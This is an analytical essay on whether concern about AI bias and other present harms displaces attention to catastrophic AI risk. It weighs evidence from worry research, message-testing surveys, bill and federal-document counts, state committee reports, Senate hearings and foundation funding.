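Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, but worry about climate change did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* links higher COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer climate tweets and presents this as support for the finite pool of worry theory. But tweets measure what people discuss, so this result fits limited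 attention at least as well as limited worry.

The evidence is still mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival theory, in which worry spreads from one threat to others. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that climate protests and wildfires between their two surveys may have offset an effect of the pandemic.

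Worry may spread more easily between two AI risks than between a virus and the climate, because the AI risks involve the same technology and often the same companies. The findings on attention are less reassuring. People might stay just as worried about an AI catastrophe during a month of news about a hiring scandal but mention it less, and politicians tend to respond to what voters bring up.

### Messages that move people to act

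Some campaigners hope to turn concern about present harms into support for rules on catastrophic risk. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to test which messages might do this. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

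Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well. They did better than messages about inequality, the theme closest to rules on biased lending and hiring. The results therefore show a stronger preference for concrete threats over abstract ones than for present harms over catastrophes. They give no reason to think that a campaign for bias audits would engage the public.

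The scores are also relative, so one theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. Choosing a message on a screen is much easier than contacting a legislator. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that public anger about chatbots linked to teenage suicides could lead to laws on safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which regulators could later use against catastrophic risks. They did not test this, and they stress that it is "not automatic". Lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, or companies might organize against further rules.

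Recent events in Congress are mixed evidence. Concern for children helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but it was also Cruz's reason for canceling a committee vote in 2026. Researchers could show one group a message about jobs or children, then ask that group and a control group about a specific bill on frontier AI, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Even a positive result would concern laws on testing and liability, not credit notices.

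### Bills, reports and hearings

Public concern may be able to grow for several risks at once, but legislatures have limited time to address them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that one risk distracts individuals from another. It leaves open whether agendas, funding and regulators' attention are affected.

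*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, surveys 62 state and 13 federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 44 were expressly meant to reduce bias in AI. Others set up commissions or dealt with data privacy. The most common approach to bias was to test or audit a system's results, and other bills required notice, appeals or human review. The survey has no matching count of bills on frontier AI, so it can't show whether attention to one subject reduced attention to the other.

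*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts both subjects in 684 federal documents dated between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. A document can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
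| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |

On these figures, discrimination has not dominated the federal agenda. But the count mixes proposals with enacted laws, and a language model sorted them. The count also leaves out most general laws, including those on credit and employment, so it understates the government's attention to individual decisions. The third row includes ordinary cyberattacks as well as catastrophic ones.

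Totals can't show displacement either, but the number of documents that mention both risks could give a hint. If discrimination and dangerous capabilities were unrelated subjects, about 16 documents (87 × 123 ÷ 684) would mention both. A much higher number would suggest that officials tend to take up the two together, and a much lower one that they choose between them. Hung and colleagues report overlaps between risks and economic sectors, but not between pairs of risks.

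*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the reports of 18 state committees on AI. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appears in 48% of the research literature the study used for comparison. The reports emphasized benefits more than risks and treated most risks briefly, so a general lack of interest in risk explains the gap at least as well as attention to present harms crowding out this risk.

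Hearings are the scarcest of these resources. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three were about rules for AI in general, one about journalism, one about election deepfakes and one about the views of industry insiders. The journalism and deepfake hearings dealt with particular present harms, but none of the six was announced as being about credit or hiring.

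### Donors and regulators

Charitable money for work on AI's present harms and on existential risk from AI comes largely from separate donors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League that year. The two sums cover different periods, so they can't show which cause is gaining. A foundation that exists to promote civil rights would probably not have spent that money on frontier safety, so its grants take little from that field.

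The trade-off should be sharper within a single agency's budget. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, will handle both fair lending and frontier AI. Researchers could use its staffing records to see whether one area diverts staff from the other, which surveys of the public would not detect.
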